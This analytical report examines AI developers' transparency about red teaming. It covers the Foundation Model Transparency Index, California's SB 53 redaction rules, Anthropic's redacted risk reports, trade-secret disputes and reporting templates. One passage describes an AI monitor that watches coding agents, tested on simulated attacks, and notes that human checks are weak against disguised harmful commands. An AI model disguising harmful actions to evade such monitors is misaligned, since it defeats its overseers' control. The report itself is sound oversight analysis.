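The Foundation Model Transparency Index has changed its method twice. For the first edition, researchers searched for public information about 10 companies and scored it against 100 indicators. For the second, seven months later, they kept the indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Wan and colleagues, who produced the third edition, give these results:

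| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| Late 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports and six that the researchers compiled | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies had not published before. On average, companies disclosed new information for 16.6 indicators, and every company that was scored in both years contributed some. If each new disclosure earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, close to the scores for 2023 and 2025.

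This is good evidence that companies had been leaving out many things they were willing to publish. No law required them to answer, and they could still withhold anything they had to protect under a contract or on a lawyer's advice. But the researchers gave companies a form to fill in and also published a ranking, so companies had a reputational reason to respond.

The new information was mainly about the computing power used in training, the rules for users, and the use of human labour to create training data. Several companies clarified that they used no such labour. Before, readers could not tell whether a company had nothing to report or was hiding something, and a one-line answer removed the doubt. The disclosures about computing power are more surprising, because companies often treat these figures as commercially sensitive. None of the three areas concerns red teaming, so the 2024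 results are only indirect evidence of what a similar request for red-team details would produce.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, partly because a company could score lower without publishing any less. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the researchers adapted the other 36. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even if the description was incomplete, but now had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also joined the sample for the first time, and six of the 13 companies did not submit a report.

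Still, some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It had produced such figures before and the form still asked for them, so the lack of a template can't explain the change. The company may have decided that the figures for its newer model would help rivals, or that they weren't worth the effort.

Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Google's fell by six and Amazon's by two. All four submitted reports in both years, so the change in how the researchers gathered information doesn't explain why Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell further. The new questions may have suited some companies better than others, but the companies' own choices probably mattered too.

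Seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted in 2025 submitted reports, down from 14 of 19 in 2024. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer. Another said its team was too busy, which is direct, if self-interested, evidence that staff time limits disclosure. A third said that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, which is unconvincing because the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses.

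One result from 2025 is more relevant to information hazards. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. An earlier study found that by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were keeping that promise. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their security measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures.

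The indicator required only a general description of companies' defences, though companies might have argued that describing them would help thieves. Even Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators, gave enough detail to earn the point. Developers could likewise use a red-teaming form to report how many people attacked a model, and for how long, without describing how they succeeded.

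### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) made part of this voluntary practice mandatory. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Before or when it releases such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also summarize:

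- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took under its own published safety framework.

A system card can serve as the report. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Red-team results on bias or self-harm would usually fall outside this definition.

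Even for weapons, SB 53 requires developers to publish only a summary. Its reporting rules don't require the number of red teamers, their hours, or which safeguards were off. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow the industry's best practices for these disclosures. A developer could therefore comply and still omit most of the fields that STREAM and the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommend.

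The law lets developers redact material when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. The table compares these grounds for redaction with the seven explanations for missing information.

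| Explanation | Can a developer cite it to justify a redaction? |
|---|---|
| Competitive secrecy | Yes, if the redaction is necessary to protect a trade secret |
| Legal liability | No |
| Information hazards | Yes, under public safety, cybersecurity or national security |
| Confidentiality agreements | Not by themselves, though the material may also be a trade secret |
| No standard format | No |
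| Release schedules | No |
| Reputational cost | No |

Researchers who count the stated reasons for redactions will find mostly trade secrets and safety, because the law accepts hardly anything else. A developer that removed a result out of embarrassment would have to give another reason or break the law. The stated reasons are still useful because someone with access to the original text can check them, but their frequency can't show how common each motive is.

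The duty to explain also applies only to redactions. If a developer never writes down the number of testers, it has nothing to redact and so, on a plain reading, doesn't have to explain the omission. This gives a cautious company a reason to write a short summary instead of a long report with visible redactions.

California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, shows how little a company may write when a law asks for a general description. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents that varied in detail. OpenAI's was short and included statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." A reader learns almost nothing from that sentence, and OpenAI could be this vague without redacting anything.

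SB 53 may have changed less than its supporters hoped because it mostly requires what large developers already publish. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this point in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Her view fits the fact that the largest developers had begun publishing their reports sooner before the law took effect. It is also a reason not to credit SB 53 when those companies publish a system card on the day of release.

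### Redactions in Anthropic's 2026 reports

The clearest examples of labelled redactions since January 2026 come from Anthropic. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. Anthropic (2025) had given the same two reasons in its pilot report, before SB 53 took effect, so the law doesn't seem to have changed the company's stated reasons.

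Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader document from February, has at least two redactions, both attributed to public safety. In one, Anthropic removed a whole appendix, including its title, so readers can't tell what it was about. The other is in a list of security controls, next to a rule that a second employee must approve access to model weights. Public safety is a plausible reason for this second redaction, since details of such a rule could help a thief, but the law's cybersecurity ground would be more precise.

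Neither document was produced solely because of SB 53. Anthropic published the *Risk Report* under its own safety policy and says it addresses the law's specific definitions in separate compliance frameworks. The report's redactions therefore show how one developer behaves now that the law is in force, but they don't show whether the law caused that behavior.

The same report describes some red teaming in detail. Anthropic uses a language model to watch for harmful actions by the AI agents that write its code. It tested this monitor on records of simulated attacks, including 37 from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the monitor caught all 37. Because Anthropic gave the number, readers can work out that a monitor that missed as many as 8% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 37. Anthropic also named the older model that generated the attacks and called them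 simple, so readers can see that the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch more sophisticated ones.

Anthropic also admitted in the report that its employees' checks on the agents' commands seem weak against even simple attempts to disguise a harmful command. A company that cared only about its image would have left that out. The report gives sample sizes and the source of the attacks for a system that protects Anthropic's own code, so it is hard to argue that these details are too sensitive for other developers to publish.

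Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, has a more troubling redaction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had a Claude model review its assessment of Claude models and published the criticisms. One criticism was that Anthropic had entirely removed one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). According to the review, "the public record is poorer for its absence," and Anthropic could have published a more abstract account.

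A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, as the review acknowledged. But the objection is specific, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. If the redacted material could have been described abstractly, the redaction was broader than safety or secrecy required. SB 53 permits only "necessary" redactions, so any document a developer publishes to comply with it could raise the same question of whether its redactions are too broad.

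In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) wrote that Anthropic's August report revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. His favourable judgment assumed that Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst of it. Readers can't ask about an omission they don't know exists, as they could about a marked redaction.

Another company's card can therefore have no black bars and still leave information out. OpenAI's revisions to its GPT-6 Astra card, for example, included no entry about the people who attacked the model. SB 53 doesn't specifically require those details, so OpenAI could omit them without marking or explaining the omission.

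### The dispute over trade secrets

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) criticized California's SB 53, two weeks before the governor signed it, and similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and it has commercial value because rivals don't know it. This could include a testing procedure, or even the fact that a developer is working on a particular capability.

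Hattingh gives the example of a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law, but readers could not then judge whether the test was good. A developer could likewise redact a new elicitation method used in red teaming.

Companies can also stretch the definition of a trade secret. Courts usually decide whether something qualifies only when someone brings a case, so until then a company can call a result a trade secret when it wants to hide it for another reason. Hattingh wanted the bills to remove the trade-secret exemption for facts that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, and to give the state a procedure for checking and contesting redactions. California already has a similar exception for some health and safety data, and federal rules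 on hazardous chemicals let the government challenge secrecy claims.

The redaction clause in the final version of SB 53 includes neither change, but it requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years. That would help an investigator who later obtained it.

Defenders of the law can reply that it requires companies to justify each redaction and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Charnock and colleagues, who studied disclosure about companies' internal models, argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the safety frameworks they must publish give regulators a written record to use if a claim later proves false or incomplete. This argument addresses false statements better than excessive redaction, because a company can call something a trade secret in good faith and still leave readers unable to judge the risk.

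Other critics think the law protects companies too little. Martinez argues that its transparency duties could put trade secrets at risk and expose developers to breach-of-contract claims, because they often use other companies' information under NDAs. The right to redact covers only published documents. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but it exempts those summaries from public records requests and limits which officials can see them.

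A stronger objection to Hattingh's proposal is that the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that this can apply to trade secrets if the government had led a company to expect confidentiality. Hattingh concludes that states should write the exception now, before developers can claim such an expectation. States could still face lawsuits if they did. xAI has challenged the training-data law in federal court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech.

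For red-team reports, the dispute is mostly about methods. Hattingh's exception could lead a developer to disclose an elicitation technique it would otherwise redact. It would do less to reveal the number of testers or the length of the exercise, because those would be hard to present as trade secrets and SB 53 doesn't specifically require them. Lawmakers who wanted those facts disclosed would do better to list them in the law.

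### Reports that go to governments

The European Union asks for more detail than California, but most of it goes to the regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), modelled on the EU's code of practice, has sections on the qualifications of evaluation teams, the resources for evaluation, independent assessors, and the contents and updates of model reports. Public reports often omit some of this information. The code encourages companies that sign it to consider publishing what they document, but doesn't require them to.

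A European official could therefore compare a developer's confidential report with its system card, which the public can't do. If only the confidential report gives the red teamers' hours, the company measured the figure and chose not to publish it. If neither document gives it, poor record-keeping is more likely.

There is little evidence so far that the code has changed public reports. Companies that had signed at least part of it scored 11 points higher than others on the 2025 index, but the code probably had little to do with this, because it came out midway through the scoring. Wan and colleagues found one sign of its influence in Google's latest safety framework, which included harmful manipulation, a risk the code also lists. This suggests that an official list can change which risks a company discusses, even if it doesn't yet make the company publish its test results.

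The White House's arrangement for testing AI models is more secretive. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, officials had finished the testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

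OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". A company that did badly could stay silent, and outsiders would not know whether the government had tested its model, which is the same uncertainty that Dye described.

A commentary in Semafor argued that the government would want to keep early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities private because it could be strategically valuable, but acknowledged that secret tests don't inspire confidence. This reason for secrecy applies much better to findings about cyberattacks than to general testing standards or a list of participating companies. It also gives developers an explanation for missing details that they didn't have a year earlier, since the government may want the secrecy more than they do.

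### What templates have changed

STREAM includes a template for developers to fill in, so its use would directly test whether developers omit information because they lack a format. There is little sign so far that developers have adopted it. The three cards that Reed and colleagues scored came out before the standard, so they are only a baseline, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for later cards. Some newer cards contain recommended details, such as the confidence intervals for attacks on Astra, but OpenAI could have added these without STREAM.

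A better sign of uptake would be a card that includes the fields all three companies omitted, such as a redacted example question or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. STREAM has listed these fields since August 2025, so a developer that still omits them can't plausibly claim it didn't know anyone wanted them, although it may have decided that a voluntary standard wasn't worth the work.

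SecureBio, an outside tester, is a more encouraging example. It helped write the AEF-1 standard with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum and has adopted it. Under its version of the standard, SecureBio asks for models without safety filters and discloses which configurations it could test. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) states that it had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and that one layer of biological content filtering was off throughout.

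SecureBio gave the versions, the length of access and the state of a safeguard in three sentences. Any contract it had with OpenAI evidently didn't prevent it from publishing these facts, so an NDA is a weak excuse for leaving them out of comparable reports. However, SecureBio helped to write both STREAM and AEF-1 and may have been willing to publish this information without either. A fairer test would be whether a tester that had previously omitted such details added them after adopting the standard.

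Reporting templates are also less settled for red teaming than for benchmark testing. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or compare them across models. It recommends standard reporting of how well safeguards resist attack and how often they block harmless requests. In August 2026, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* was still developing methods and reporting practices for biological evaluations. The lack of a standard is therefore still a reasonable explanation for missing measures of a safeguard's strength, but not for a missing headcount, which developers can report without an agreed method.

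*Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat et al., 2023), a study of ordinary model documentation, found a large gap between public model cards and the original proposal for them. The researchers then built DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to complete their documentation while they are developing a model, especially the parts about ethics. A laboratory study suggested that the tool improved documentation. The timing of such prompts may be important for red teaming, because testers who aren't reminded to record their hours from the first day can't recover them when a template arrives the week before launch. But participants in a laboratory study don't have to get a lawyer's approval or protect a product's reputation.

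*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which offers authors a template. Authors filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A heading alone was evidently not enough to get many of them to write about their models' weaknesses. Most of these authors were not large companies with red teams, so some probably had no evaluation to report.

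Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This tested whether users respond to better documentation, not whether a template makes authors more open. If the effect is real, developers have a commercial reason to document their models. That reason may not extend to publishing a detailed list of successful attacks, which could put customers off.

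A format alone therefore seems to have a small effect. The large increase in disclosure in 2024 came when researchers sent companies a form, set a deadline, discussed the answers with them and published a ranking. When many companies declined to repeat the exercise, having a form did not make up for their absence. For red-team reports, a template would probably lead developers to disclose details that are harmless and easy to provide, if customers or regulators also asked for those details by name. It would help less with repeated tests, which take time, or with embarrassing results, which developers can leave out of any format that lets them write a summary.
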